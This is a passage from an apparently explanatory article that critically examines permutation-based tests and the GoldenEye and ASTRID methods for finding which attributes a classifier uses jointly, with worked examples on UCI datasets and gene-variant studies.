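Henelius and colleagues describe Test 2 as equivalent to their own test with every attribute in its own group, but their test statistic differs because they shuffle only the training data and measure accuracy on separate, unshuffled test rows. In the example with the three markers, naïve Bayes would learn the same rule from the shuffled rows and still make no errors, so their test would correctly indicate that it had not learned an interaction. Leaving the test rows unshuffled seems the better design for testing what a classifier has learned.

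The p-value is also a poor guide to how much an interaction matters. On credit-a, a UCI dataset of credit card applications, the support vector machine had an accuracy of 0.871, and shuffling every column separately lowered it to 0.847 on average. This loss of 2.4 percentage points was significant in Henelius and colleagues' test (p = 0.028), though it was much smaller than the loss of almost 17 points on the four-attribute dataset.

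### Results on many datasets

Ojala and Garriga ran both tests on 33 UCI datasets with four classifiers, which gives 132 results per test. At a threshold of 0.05, about seven would be significant by chance if there were nothing to find, so they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They conclude that Test 2 clearly reveals whether a classifier exploits the dependency between attributes, though the example with the three markers is a reason to read "exploits" loosely.

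Henelius and colleagues analysed ten datasets with a support vector machine and a random forest. Before any correction, Test 2 was significant for eight datasets with each classifier. The exceptions were diabetes and soybean for the support vector machine, and diabetes and credit-a for the random forest.

The most common correction, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 20 results and a false discovery rate of 5%, the limit for rank i is 0.05 × i/20. Thirteen of the p-values round to 0.00 and pass. The next two, 0.02 and 0.03 on the balance-scale dataset, also pass. The sixteenth, the support vector machine's result on credit-a, is reported as 0.04. Its limit is exactly 0.04, so whether it passes depends on the digits lost in rounding. At least 15 of the 20 results therefore remain significant.

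Most of these classifiers did worse without the dependence, but ten datasets are too few to show how common that is in general. Henelius and colleagues also picked datasets on which both algorithms already performed reasonably well, so their selection was less likely to include interactions that these algorithms cannot learn.

### Which attributes interact?

A low p-value in Test 2 is evidence against the hypothesis that all attributes are independent of each other within each class. It does not identify which attributes are dependent. A dataset with eight attributes has 247 subsets of two or more, and an interaction in any of them could be responsible.

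Searching the data for the most promising pair and then testing that pair on the same rows can produce many false positives. Edwards and colleagues showed this on simulated data without any genetic effects, using MDR to find the best combination and ordinary logistic regression to test it for interaction. At a threshold of 0.05, they found a significant interaction in 46% of the datasets, compared with 4.7% when they picked pairs at random, which is close to the expected 5%. The search had already selected the pair that looked most like an interaction by chance, and the regression did not adjust for that selection. To correct for this, they repeated the whole search on every shuffled dataset.

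Another option is to keep some columns together when shuffling. *A method for finding epistatic effects of maternal and fetal variants* tests a given set of gene variants in families by reassembling the families at random, one position in the DNA at a time. It treats linked variants, which tend to be inherited together, as a single position, so their dependence survives the shuffle and cannot be mistaken for a joint effect on the disease. An analyst can likewise shuffle any columns of a table as a block within each class. If the classifier then performs as well as it did on the original data, it did not need any of the dependence between the blocks.

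## How can one find which attributes a classifier uses together?

Shuffling columns in blocks only helps if one knows which columns belong in the same block. Trying every grouping is feasible only for the smallest datasets, since eight attributes can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways and 36 attributes in about 3.8 × 10³⁰ ways. GoldenEye and its successor ASTRID both use a greedy search instead. They start with all the attributes in one group and detach them one by one, each time choosing the attribute whose removal does the least harm and never reversing a choice.

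To measure the harm from shuffling, GoldenEye trains the classifier once and then has it classify shuffled rows, while ASTRID retrains the classifier on each shuffled dataset.

### GoldenEye

GoldenEye shuffles the data within each class, keeping the columns of a group together. Fidelity is the share of rows for which the trained classifier's prediction stays the same after the shuffle. A mistake that the classifier makes both before and after the shuffle lowers its accuracy but not its fidelity.

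On a poster about the method, Henelius and colleagues use a toy classifier that computes (A1 + A2)A3 from three binary attributes. In Boolean notation a sum means "or" and a product means "and", so the prediction is positive if A3 is 1 and at least one of A1 and A2 is 1.

Suppose a large dataset contains all eight combinations of values equally often, and the class always agrees with the rule. In the positive rows, A3 is always 1, while A1 and A2 are each 1 in two thirds of the rows and never both 0. If GoldenEye shuffles A1 and A2 separately, both will be 0 in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of these rows, and the prediction there changes to negative. In the negative rows, A3 is 1 in a fifth and at least one of A1 and A2 is 1 in three fifths, but these conditions never hold in the same row. Shuffling A3 separately from the other two changes the prediction to positive in 1/5 × 3/5 = 12% of these rows. The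 other figures can be calculated in the same way.

| Grouping | Fidelity in positive rows | Fidelity in negative rows | Fidelity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1 | 0.880 | 0.925 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.878 |

GoldenEye starts at the bottom of this table, shuffling every attribute separately, and uses the fidelity, here 0.878, to set a threshold. Then it goes back to the single group and detaches the attribute that lowers the fidelity least, which is A3. It keeps detaching attributes until the next detachment would push the fidelity below the threshold. It then stores the attributes that are still together as a group and starts over from the current grouping to look for more groups.

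In the example, the next step would separate A1 from A2 and lower the fidelity to the baseline. Any threshold above 0.878 and up to 0.925 therefore gives the grouping {1, 2}, {3}, while a higher threshold gives {1, 2, 3}. Both groupings are defensible. A1 and A2 are the pair whose combination matters most to the classifier's predictions, but A3 also interacts with both of them in the non-additive sense, because changing A1 has no effect on the prediction when A3 is 0. Detaching A3 changed 7.5% of the predictions, and the threshold determines whether that is acceptable.

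Henelius and colleagues later called GoldenEye's approach a heuristic. In ASTRID, they replaced the fidelity threshold with a statistical test of whether a grouping fits the data.

### How ASTRID shuffles the data

As defined earlier, a grouping into groups S fits the data if

P(X | C) = ∏ P(X_S | C),

where X_S contains only the columns in S. Nobody knows the distribution of a real dataset, so one can't draw new rows from this product to see what they would look like. Henelius and colleagues get around this by shuffling the rows they have, under two constraints:

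1. A value may move only to a row of the same class.
2. Columns in the same group move together.

Suppose two ill patients have the values (high, high, 70) and (low, low, 50), and the grouping is {1, 2}, {3}. The shuffle either leaves the rows as they are or turns them into (high, high, 50) and (low, low, 70). It cannot produce (high, low, 70), because the first two values have to stay together.

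The argument that makes Test 2 valid also works for groups. If the grouping fits, the two original rows have the probability

P(high, high | ill) × P(70 | ill) × P(low, low | ill) × P(50 | ill).

The shuffled rows have the same four factors in a different order, so they are as probable as the original rows. This doesn't hold for a grouping that separates attributes 1 and 2 when they depend on each other. Shuffling could then produce a row with the values high and low, whose probability would include the factor P(high, low | ill). That factor may be much smaller than the original factors, or even zero.

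The shuffle also produces every permitted dataset with the same probability. Henelius and colleagues state this as one lemma and the equal probability of the datasets themselves as another. Together, the lemmas imply that the original data are exchangeable with the shuffled data if the grouping fits, so a test like Test 2 is valid for any grouping.

### Deciding whether a grouping passes

ASTRID shuffles only the training rows and measures accuracy on untouched test rows, so the accuracy the classifier loses is the part that depended on the interactions the shuffling broke.

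The two ASTRID papers use slightly different rules to decide whether a grouping passes, both based on 250 shuffled datasets. In the workshop paper, Henelius and colleagues take the interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the 250 accuracies. The grouping passes if the upper end is at least as high as the accuracy on the original data. The lower end does not matter, because a classifier that does better after the shuffle did not need the dependence that the shuffle broke.

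In the longer paper, Henelius and colleagues compute a p-value with the formula from Test 2, and the grouping passes if p is at least 0.05. With 250 shuffles, at least 12 must match or beat the original accuracy, because (12 + 1)/251 = 0.052, whereas 11 would give 0.048. The interval rule requires about 13, so the two rules will rarely give different results.

A grouping that fails has probably separated attributes that interact, but a pass is as ambiguous as a high p-value in Test 2. Henelius and colleagues warn that the method tends to divide the attributes too finely if the classifier can't capture the structure of the data.

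A more capable classifier doesn't entirely solve this, because accuracy depends only on the predicted labels. Suppose that half the patients are ill in the earlier example, where a medical test that is right 90% of the time was entered in three columns. The correct grouping keeps the copies together. If ASTRID separates them, the classifier learns from the shuffled training data to predict the result that most of the three copies show. The copies always agree in the unshuffled test rows, so the classifier is still right 90% of the time and the incorrect grouping passes the accuracy test.

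The shuffle did change the classifier in this example. After three positive results, it now puts the odds of illness at 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, when the correct odds are 9 to 1. Henelius and colleagues chose accuracy for simplicity and note that other performance measures would also work. A measure that penalises overconfident probabilities would have revealed the dependence between the copies. When accuracy is the measure, a grouping that passes captures the structure of the data only "to the extent needed by the classifier", as they put it.

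### The search for the finest grouping

ASTRID searches for the grouping with the most groups among those that pass, since the single group of all attributes always passes. Henelius and colleagues prefer this grouping because it contains no irrelevant interactions and because small groups are easier to interpret than large ones.

One shuffled dataset gives a noisy estimate of accuracy, so the search uses the average over 100 of them. It has four steps:

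1. **Sort the attributes.** Start with all of them in one group. Try detaching each one, and keep the detachment that leaves the highest average accuracy. Repeat this with the attributes still in the group, leaving the detached ones on their own, until the group is empty. Write down the order in which the attributes came out.
2. **Score the gaps.** For each gap between neighbours in this order, divide the attributes into two groups at the gap and estimate the accuracy.
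3. **Build one grouping of each size.** To get k groups, cut the order at the k − 1 gaps with the highest accuracy.
4. **Test the groupings.** Keep the one with the most groups among those that pass.

The experiments use half of the rows for training, a quarter for estimating accuracy during the search, and the last quarter for the test in step 4. A grouping that looked good during the search because of a lucky set of test rows is therefore tested again on new ones. This protection is only partial, since the search and the test in step 4 use the same training rows.

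### The four-attribute example

On the synthetic dataset from the beginning, in which only attributes 1 and 2 interact, ASTRID with the support vector machine detached attribute 4 (the noise) first and attribute 3 second. The order of attributes 1 and 2 is arbitrary, because detaching either one produces the same four separate columns. With the random forest, their order was reversed.

The order 4, 3, 2, 1 has three gaps. Cutting at the first gives {4}, {1, 2, 3}, and cutting at the second gives {3, 4}, {1, 2}. Only cutting at the third gap separates attributes 1 and 2, so ASTRID uses that gap last. Henelius and colleagues report the following results for the groupings ASTRID built.

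| Grouping | Support vector machine: accuracy | p-value | Random forest: accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.904 | – | 0.904 | – |
| {4}, {1, 2, 3} | 0.904 | 0.614 | 0.902 | 0.486 |
| {4}, {3}, {1, 2} | 0.899 | 0.378 | 0.905 | 0.594 |
| {4}, {3}, {2}, {1} | 0.738 | 0.004 | 0.720 | 0.004 |

With three groups, the support vector machine's accuracy fell by half a percentage point on average, or just over one of the 250 test rows. On 94 of the 250 shuffled datasets it did at least as well as on the original. With four groups its best result was 0.824, far below 0.904. The finest grouping that passes is therefore {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, which matches how the researchers constructed the data.

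This interaction was easy to find because breaking it reduced the classifier's accuracy so much. The accuracies for the three-group solution had a standard deviation of 0.008, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, the upper end of the interval is about 1.3 percentage points above their average. On this dataset, a grouping that lowered accuracy by one percentage point would normally pass, and ASTRID would miss the interaction responsible for the drop.

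For naïve Bayes, whose accuracy stayed at 0.756 under every grouping, ASTRID returns {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}. This grouping correctly describes how naïve Bayes works, but it is wrong about the data.

The documentation of the R package *ASTRID* contains another run of this example. The support vector machine had an accuracy of 0.89 with two groups, 0.88 with three and 0.73 with four. ASTRID detached attribute 3 before attribute 4 this time but found the same grouping.

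One can check these figures against theory. In the package's version of the dataset, attributes 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 in one class and −0.95 in the other. The arcsine formula from the discussion of Test 2 gives 89.9% as the best possible accuracy with only these two attributes. Attribute 3 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other. Its sign alone gives the correct class in 72.6% of rows, almost exactly the accuracy that remained after the shuffle separated attributes 1 and 2.

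### When the search is guaranteed to work

Henelius and colleagues prove that the search finds the best grouping of a given size if accuracy is monotonic. Here, the true groups are the groups in the best grouping. Accuracy is monotonic if it is always lower under one grouping than under another when the first splits every true group that the second splits, and at least one more.

The proof follows the two stages of the search. Once ASTRID has detached one member of a true group, that group is broken. Detaching another of its members breaks no other group, whereas detaching a member of an intact group does. Under monotonicity, ASTRID will therefore finish one group before it starts the next, so the members of each true group end up next to each other in the order. In the second stage, a cut breaks a true group only if it falls inside one, so the gaps with the highest accuracy are the boundaries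 between groups.

Accuracy isn't monotonic, as Henelius and colleagues acknowledge. They say the assumption seems to hold well in practice and compare it to assuming that data follow a normal distribution, which can be useful even when it isn't exactly true. This is reasonable for an exploratory method, but it's easy to construct cases where the search goes wrong.

One problem arises when a group has a weak member. Suppose the true groups are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Detaching attribute 1 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, breaking up {5, 6} lowers it by two, and detaching any of attributes 2, 3 and 4 lowers it by eight. ASTRID detaches attribute 1 first. To satisfy monotonicity, it would then have to detach attribute 2, 3 or 4, since their group is already broken. Instead it detaches 5 and 6 next, because this lowers accuracy much less, and only then 2, 3 and 4.

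The order now splits the true group {1, 2, 3, 4} in two, so no way of cutting the order gives the correct grouping, and ASTRID never tries it. If the test does not detect the loss of one point, the result is {1}, {5, 6}, {2, 3, 4}, which is nearly right. If the test detects that loss, every division of the order into two or more groups fails, and ASTRID returns all six attributes as a single group.

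Another problem arises when two interactions contain the same information. Suppose the class is the XOR of attributes 1 and 2 and also the XOR of attributes 3 and 4, while the two pairs are otherwise unrelated. A classifier can get every row right with either pair. If the shuffle separates attributes 1 and 2, the classifier learns to use 3 and 4 and loses no accuracy. The groupings {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2}, {3}, {4} therefore both pass, and both have more groups than the correct grouping, {1, 2}, {3, 4}. Which of them ASTRID returns, if either, depends on chance variation in the estimated accuracies. An analyst who sees one of them will miss one of the two interactions.

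This ambiguity comes from judging groupings by accuracy. The distribution has only one finest grouping. For example, suppose {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}, {2, 4} both fit. The second grouping implies that, within each class, attribute 1 is independent of 2 and 3 is independent of 4. Together with the first grouping, this implies that all four attributes are independent within each class, so {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} also fits. The same argument works for any two groupings that fit.

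Henelius and colleagues caution that ASTRID is a randomised algorithm whose groupings are not necessarily unique, and that their stability depends on the classifier, the size of the dataset and the strength of the interactions. It is worth running ASTRID several times with different random splits of the rows to see which groups recur.

### What the search costs

ASTRID trains the classifier about 79,000 times to analyse a dataset with 36 attributes. The sorting step tries 36 detachments in the first round, 35 in the second and so on, for a total of 36 × 37 / 2 = 666. Scoring the gaps adds 35 groupings. Each of these 701 estimates requires 100 trainings, or 70,100 in total. Testing the 36 resulting groupings requires 250 trainings each, which adds 9,000.

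That is far fewer than an exhaustive search needs, but the count still grows with the square of the number of attributes. With 1,000 attributes, it would be about 50 million. With four attributes, the greedy search saves almost nothing, since it makes 13 estimates and there are only 15 possible groupings.

The dataset with the most attributes in the experiments was kr-vs-kp, which describes chess endgames with 36 attributes and 3,196 rows. Henelius and colleagues report that the analysis took 222 minutes with the support vector machine and 189 with the random forest, using unoptimised code. In the workshop paper, they report about 42 minutes for each with the same numbers of shuffles, so the absolute times are not very informative.

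The time also depends heavily on how long the classifier takes to train. On the vowel dataset, which has only 13 attributes, the longer paper reports 9 minutes for the support vector machine and 223 for the random forest. GoldenEye avoids most of this training time because it trains the classifier only once and then needs only new predictions.

An analyst can save time by using fewer shuffles, but with only 19 the p-value can't fall below 0.05. No grouping could then be rejected, so ASTRID would put every attribute in its own group regardless of the data.

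### What a grouping cannot express

Every attribute belongs to exactly one group, so a grouping cannot represent pairs that overlap. Suppose drug 2 is dangerous when taken with either drug 1 or drug 3, but drugs 1 and 3 are harmless together. The grouping {1, 2}, {3} separates drugs 2 and 3, and {1}, {2, 3} separates drugs 1 and 2. If the classifier needs both dangerous pairs, only {1, 2, 3} will pass, and a drug regulator who sees this group can't tell that patients may safely take drugs 1 and 3 together.

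Longer chains of pairs merge in the same way. A group of ten attributes that arises only from interacting pairs may contain anywhere from nine to 45 such pairs.

In some cases, a more flexible description of the distribution would preserve this detail. If attributes 1 and 3 are independent once the class and attribute 2 are known, then

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | C) = P(x₁, x₂ | C) × P(x₃ | x₂, C).

Attribute 2 appears in both factors, which a grouping doesn't allow. Bayesian networks, which represent a distribution as a graph of dependencies, can express this structure. To test it by shuffling, one would have to move the values of attribute 3 only among rows with the same class and the same value of attribute 2. If attribute 2 were numerical, such as blood pressure, few rows would share a value, so little could be shuffled.

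One also can't tell from a group of three whether its members interact in pairs or only all at once. Suppose the class depends on whether the number of ones among three fair bits is odd or even. Any two of the bits are independent within each class, but all three together determine the class. If the classifier can learn this rule, ASTRID would return {1, 2, 3}, just as it does for the three drugs.

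The analyst can distinguish the two cases by removing attribute 3 from the dataset and testing whether the classifier still loses accuracy when the shuffle separates attributes 1 and 2. With the three bits, the classifier can only guess without the third, so separating the other two doesn't lower its accuracy further. With the drugs, the data still contains the dangerous combination of 1 and 2, so separating them will lower accuracy if the combination is common enough.

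An attribute in a group of its own may be either useful or worthless. Attributes 3 and 4 in the synthetic dataset both end up alone, although only attribute 3 carries information about the class. Shuffling a single column within classes preserves its main effect, so it doesn't reduce accuracy in either case. To separate the two cases, GoldenEye tests which of the lone attributes it can prune after it has found the final grouping. On a dataset like this one, an analyst would expect it to prune attribute 4 and keep attribute 3.

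## What did the grouping method find on real datasets?

Henelius and colleagues ran ASTRID on ten UCI datasets with a support vector machine and a random forest, both at default settings. They first removed rows with missing values and columns that never vary. The final test used a quarter of the remaining rows. The last two columns of the table give the number of groups ASTRID returned, with the size of the largest group in brackets.

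| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance-scale | 625 | 4 | 3 (2) | 3 (2) |
| diabetes | 768 | 8 | 8 (1) | 8 (1) |
| vowel | 990 | 13 | 3 (11) | 3 (11) |
| credit-a | 653 | 15 | 12 (4) | 15 (1) |
| vote | 232 | 16 | 8 (9) | 10 (7) |
| segment | 2,310 | 18 | 3 (16) | 4 (15) |
| vehicle | 846 | 18 | 3 (15) | 3 (13) |
| mushroom | 5,644 | 21 | 15 (7) | 14 (8) |
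| soybean | 682 | 35 | 35 (1) | 24 (12) |
| kr-vs-kp | 3,196 | 36 | 33 (4) | 16 (21) |

### Do classifiers use few interactions?

Henelius and colleagues remark that in many cases the classifiers appear to use few interactions. This fits credit-a and also diabetes, where every attribute ended up in a group by itself with both classifiers. It doesn't fit segment, vehicle and vowel, where between 72% and 89% of the attributes stayed in one group. Over all ten datasets, 70 of the 184 attributes share a group with at least one other attribute with the support vector machine, and 93 do with the random forest.

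The three datasets with large groups all contain several measurements of one object: a patch of an image, the silhouette of a vehicle or the sound of a vowel. These measurements tend to depend on each other. In the segment dataset, some columns are calculated from others. For example, the brightness of a patch is the average of its red, green and blue values.

On soybean and kr-vs-kp, the support vector machine gave many more groups than the random forest and was less accurate (0.844 against 0.964 on soybean, and 0.917 against 0.982 on kr-vs-kp). It probably failed to learn some interactions that the random forest learned. With better settings, it might have given a coarser grouping.

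The correct grouping for balance-scale puts all four attributes in a single group, but ASTRID returned three groups with both classifiers. The dataset's 625 rows cover every way of placing a weight from 1 to 5 at a distance from 1 to 5 on each side of a scale. The scale tips to the side with the larger product of weight and distance, and the class records whether it tips left, tips right or balances. Among the rows that tip left, some have a left weight of 1, and in others the remaining three attributes are all 1. No left-tipping row has both, because the scale would then balance. The left weight therefore depends on the other three attributes within this class, and similar examples rule out every other way of dividing the four.

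ASTRID missed this dependence because breaking it only slightly reduces the classifier's accuracy. Comparing two products is equivalent to comparing two sums of logarithms, so a score with one term per attribute is enough to determine which way the scale tips. In the longer ASTRID paper, Henelius and colleagues report that the random forest's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.78 on average under its three-group solution, or about six more errors on the 156 test rows. The grouping still passed, with a p-value of 0.20.

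The diabetes result also doesn't mean that the attributes are independent. Two of the eight are a woman's age and her number of pregnancies, and older women have had more years in which to become pregnant. The grouping into eight single attributes shows only that neither classifier became detectably worse without the dependence among them. The random forest improved slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72.

### How members of Congress voted

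The vote dataset records how members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 issues in 1984. The class is the member's party. With the support vector machine, ASTRID put nine issues in one group:

- crime, handicapped infants, religious groups in schools, and the right to sue under Superfund (a programme for cleaning up toxic waste)
- the budget resolution
- the MX missile, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, and aid to El Salvador

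Each of the other seven issues ended up in its own group. They were water project cost sharing, cutbacks to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a freeze on physicians' fees, education spending, duty-free exports, an export act concerning South Africa, and immigration.

Henelius and colleagues describe the group of nine as roughly military and foreign policy issues plus economic and social issues, and the seven single issues as mostly domestic economic and export issues. The first description is so broad that it would also cover most of the seven. For example, education spending is a social issue, and exports to South Africa are a foreign policy issue. There are 11,440 ways to choose nine issues out of 16, and a reader who knows American politics could probably find a theme in many of them. The grouping would be more convincing if someone had predicted it before running ASTRID, or if the same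 nine issues had appeared again with other random splits.

The evidence for this grouping is also thin. A quarter of 232 rows is 58, so an accuracy of 0.931 means the original classifier got 54 of them right. The interval for the shuffled data ran from 52 to 54 correct. If the original classifier had got one more right, it would have fallen outside that interval and the grouping would have been rejected.

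Henelius and colleagues conclude that the classifier does not use any of the seven single issues jointly with another issue, but passing the test cannot establish this. The single issues can still be important, since the vote on physicians' fees alone identifies the party of about 96% of the members who voted on it.

### Credit applications

In the credit-a data, the class is the bank's decision on an application. The most informative rows are those for the support vector machine, for which Henelius and colleagues report the result at every number of groups.

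| Groups | Attributes that still share a group | Average accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 15 | 0.871 | – |
| 5 | {7, 13, 14} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11, 15} | 0.867 | 0.426 |
| 10 | {4, 5} and {3, 8, 9, 10, 11} | 0.868 | 0.510 |
| 11 | {4, 5} and {3, 9, 10, 11} | 0.861 | 0.267 |
| 12 | {3, 9, 10, 11} | 0.856 | 0.056 |
| 13 | {9, 10, 11} | 0.847 | 0.024 |
| 15 | none | 0.847 | 0.028 |

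ASTRID returns the grouping with 12 groups, which is the last grouping with a p-value of at least 0.05. The test used about 163 applications, so each accounts for 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Going from one group to 12 lowered the accuracy by 1.5 points, or two to three applications. The p-value of 0.056 means that 13 of the 250 shuffled datasets gave at least the original accuracy, one more than the minimum for a pass. Detaching attribute 3 as well lowers the accuracy by another one or two applications on average, and the grouping then fails.

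The people who published the data replaced the attributes' names and values with meaningless symbols to protect the applicants, so nobody can check the groups against knowledge of banking. But one can check them against the data. The step from 11 to 12 groups is a mistake, because ASTRID's final grouping separates columns 4 and 5, which contain the same information in different codes and so are as dependent as two attributes can be. The values u, y and l in column 4 always occur with g, p and gg, respectively, in column 5.

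Henelius and colleagues suggest using such groups to select attributes for a smaller dataset. In the 11-group solution, for example, they recommend considering attributes 4 and 5 together because the two are likely to interact. That advice would be harmful here if it led an analyst to keep both columns, because the second is a copy of the first and adds nothing.

### Why the errors favour finer groupings

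Suppose breaking an interaction makes a classifier wrong about one extra applicant in a hundred. A test set of 163 rows will contain 1.6 such applicants on average, and in about half of random splits it will contain one or none. Accuracy already varies by about one row from shuffle to shuffle, so such a small loss will usually go unnoticed.

ASTRID keeps splitting as far as the test allows, so every interaction the test misses makes the grouping finer. A small test set therefore has the same effect as a classifier that can't learn the interactions. Orlenko and Moore (2021), in *A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association*, note that some learning algorithms can't detect non-additive interactions or have too little power to do so.

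Testing many groupings adds to the problem because ASTRID keeps the finest grouping that passes. If even one grouping that is too fine passes by chance, the answer is wrong. This differs from the usual concern with many tests, which is that some will reject a true hypothesis by chance. For credit-a, the groupings with 13, 14 and 15 groups all had to fail for ASTRID to stop at 12.

The two ASTRID papers make it possible to see how much the results vary between runs. They have nine UCI datasets in common, which gives 18 results with the two classifiers. The accuracies on the original data agree to two decimals in all 18 cases, so the researchers probably used the same splits. Even so, the number of groups differs in seven cases:

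| Dataset and classifier | Groups in the longer paper | Groups in the workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| segment, support vector machine | 4 | 3 |
| vehicle, support vector machine | 4 | 3 |
| kr-vs-kp, random forest | 12 | 16 |
| segment, random forest | 6 | 4 |
| soybean, random forest | 23 | 24 |
| vehicle, random forest | 6 | 3 |
| vowel, random forest | 4 | 3 |

The slightly different rules for passing may explain some of this, and random shuffling the rest. In the longer paper, five of the 18 final groupings have a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 after rounding, so a few different shuffles could have changed the outcome. New splits of the rows would probably add more variation.

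### When shuffling improves a classifier

On kr-vs-kp, shuffling the training data made the support vector machine more accurate. Henelius and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.917 on the original data and an interval of 0.922 to 0.924 for the grouping with 33 groups, a difference of four or five of the 799 chess positions in the test. Shuffling may also break up chance combinations in the training data, which would leave the classifier less noise to fit and could explain the improvement.

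ASTRID accepts this grouping because it rejects only those that lower accuracy. That is reasonable for finding what the classifier needs, but less so for testing whether the groups are independent. If they were independent, the accuracy with the original data would be as likely to rank near the bottom as near the top. Here at least 95% of the shuffled datasets gave higher accuracy than the original, which is evidence against independence. An analyst who wants to learn about the data should therefore be suspicious of a p-value very close to 1.

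### Surrogate data and split surveys

Henelius and colleagues propose using a grouping to create surrogate data that an organisation could share in place of the original records. They shuffled the credit data using the grouping with five groups and trained the support vector machine on the result. Its average accuracy was 0.867, compared with 0.871 on the original data, a difference of less than one test row. Only 0.1% of the 327 distinct training rows remained intact. Henelius and colleagues call this anonymisation "very efficient".

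However, counting intact rows is a weak measure of privacy, because a row stops counting as intact when a single value changes. Suppose somebody shuffles only one column, in which all values are different, within each class and leaves the other 14 columns alone. On average, one value per class will land back in its own row, so about two of the 327 rows (0.6%) will be intact. By this measure the data would look almost perfectly anonymous, although each applicant's other 14 values would still be together.

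The actual shuffle moved more than that, but it kept nine of the 15 attributes and the credit decision together. Anyone who knows a few of these nine values for an applicant may be able to find the row and read the rest. A stricter standard, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying values to occur in at least k rows, which within-class shuffling doesn't ensure.

Henelius and colleagues found that one classifier learned about equally well from the surrogate data and the original data. This doesn't establish their stronger claim that the two have the same class-conditional distribution. With the 12-group solution, the shuffled data would include applicants with u in column 4 and p in column 5, a combination that doesn't occur in the original.

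The same idea could shorten a survey. Researchers would first find a grouping from a small initial dataset, then ask each new participant only the questions in some of the groups. They would combine answers from different people of the same class into complete rows. To do this, they need to know each person's class from another source, such as the bank's record of its credit decisions. If the groups are independent within each class, combining answers from different people does not affect how a classifier trains on the data.

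Shuffling the credit data simulates such a survey, so the accuracy of 0.867 is encouraging, although Henelius and colleagues did not report a trial with real participants. One drawback is that nobody can use the combined rows to study how answers in different groups relate to each other. A grouping that works for predicting credit decisions may also not work for predicting something else.

### Drugs and genes

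Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues studied interactions between drugs in *GoldenEye++* (2015), a successor to GoldenEye that came before ASTRID. No other research group seems to have published a test of ASTRID. The most similar method in genetics is the permuted random forest, which Li, Malley and colleagues developed to find pairs of gene variants that affect a disease together (*Detecting gene-gene interactions using a permutation-based random forest method*, 2016).

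Li and colleagues train a random forest once on the original data. For each pair of variants, they first shuffle the two columns independently of each other within the patients and within the healthy controls. Then, starting again from the original data, they shuffle the two columns together. Both shuffles cut the pair's ties to all other variants, but only the first cuts the tie between the two. The difference in the forest's error between the two shuffles, averaged over ten repetitions, measures how much the forest relies on that tie. They rank all pairs by this difference.

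To test the method, they simulated 16,000 datasets in which two variants affected a disease only in combination. The results depended strongly on the number of other variants. In one of the harder settings, genes explained 5% of the variation in the disease and each dataset had 2,000 people. The method ranked the right pair first in all datasets with five variants, but in only 30% of those with 25. Doubling the number of people raised that to 87%. Even 30% is far better than chance, since choosing one of the 300 pairs at random would succeed 0.3% of the time.

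Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no p-value. But its ranking has a top result even when no variants interact. Every simulated dataset contained an interacting pair, so the success rates don't indicate how often the method would give a false positive.

They also applied the method to seven variants in 354 patients with bladder cancer and 560 controls. For one pair of variants, the error was 41.00% when they shuffled the two separately and 33.76% when they shuffled them together. For the other 20 pairs, the difference was below one percentage point. The shuffled rows came from the forest's training data, so these figures are not error rates for new patients. Always predicting "healthy" would give an error of 38.7%.

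Both variants in this pair are in XPD, a gene involved in DNA repair. Nearby variants are often inherited together, so they can be dependent among patients and among controls even if they don't affect the disease jointly. Shuffling them separately creates combinations that few real people have, and the forest may misclassify these because its training data contained hardly any of them. The two variants interact in the class-conditional sense, but this doesn't show that one changes the other's effect on cancer risk, which is what geneticists usually care about.

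Li and colleagues point out that MDR, the search method described earlier, also ranked this pair first. This gives the result some support, because MDR compares the ratio of patients to controls for each combination of variants. But MDR can also favour a pair because of main effects, and Li and colleagues had chosen these seven variants because earlier work on the same data had identified the pair.

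In a larger bladder cancer dataset, they compared their results with a network of 39 variants that some of them had earlier helped build using information theory. They split the network into three clusters, since their method works better with fewer variants, and in each cluster selected as many pairs as the network had there. The overlap in the three clusters was 29%, 85% and 70%. Unlike ASTRID, the permuted random forest has also been used by another group. *Rad51 paralogs and the risk of unselected breast cancer* extended it from pairs to triplets and included age and smoking alongside the gene variants.

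## How can the strength of an interaction be measured?

ASTRID finds groups of attributes that a classifier needs to combine, but it doesn't measure how strong the interactions within each group are. A group of three may contain one pair whose interaction determines many predictions and another whose interaction hardly matters. Most measures of strength use the second definition of interaction, non-additivity, and calculate how far a classifier's score is from a sum of functions of single attributes.

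### Splitting a score into parts

The functional ANOVA decomposition (the abbreviation stands for analysis of variance) writes a score F as a sum with one term for every set of attributes:

F(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + terms for three or more attributes.

The constant g₀ is the average score, each gⱼ is the contribution of one attribute, and each gⱼₖ is what a pair of attributes adds beyond their individual contributions. With eight attributes there are 256 terms: the constant, eight for single attributes, 28 for pairs and 219 for groups of three or more.

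Without a further condition, the terms are not unique, because any function of x₁ can be moved from g₁ into g₁₂ without changing the sum. If the attributes are independent, the usual condition is that every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its attributes while the others stay fixed. A pair term then can't contain anything that a single-attribute term could express.

Suppose a score is 1 for patients who take both of two drugs and 0 for everyone else, and that half the patients take each drug, independently of the other. The average score is 1/4. Among patients who take drug 1 the average is 1/2, and among the rest it is 0, so the term for drug 1 is +1/4 for patients who take it and −1/4 for those who don't. The same holds for drug 2. The pair term is what remains of a patient's score after subtracting the overall average and the two single-drug terms.

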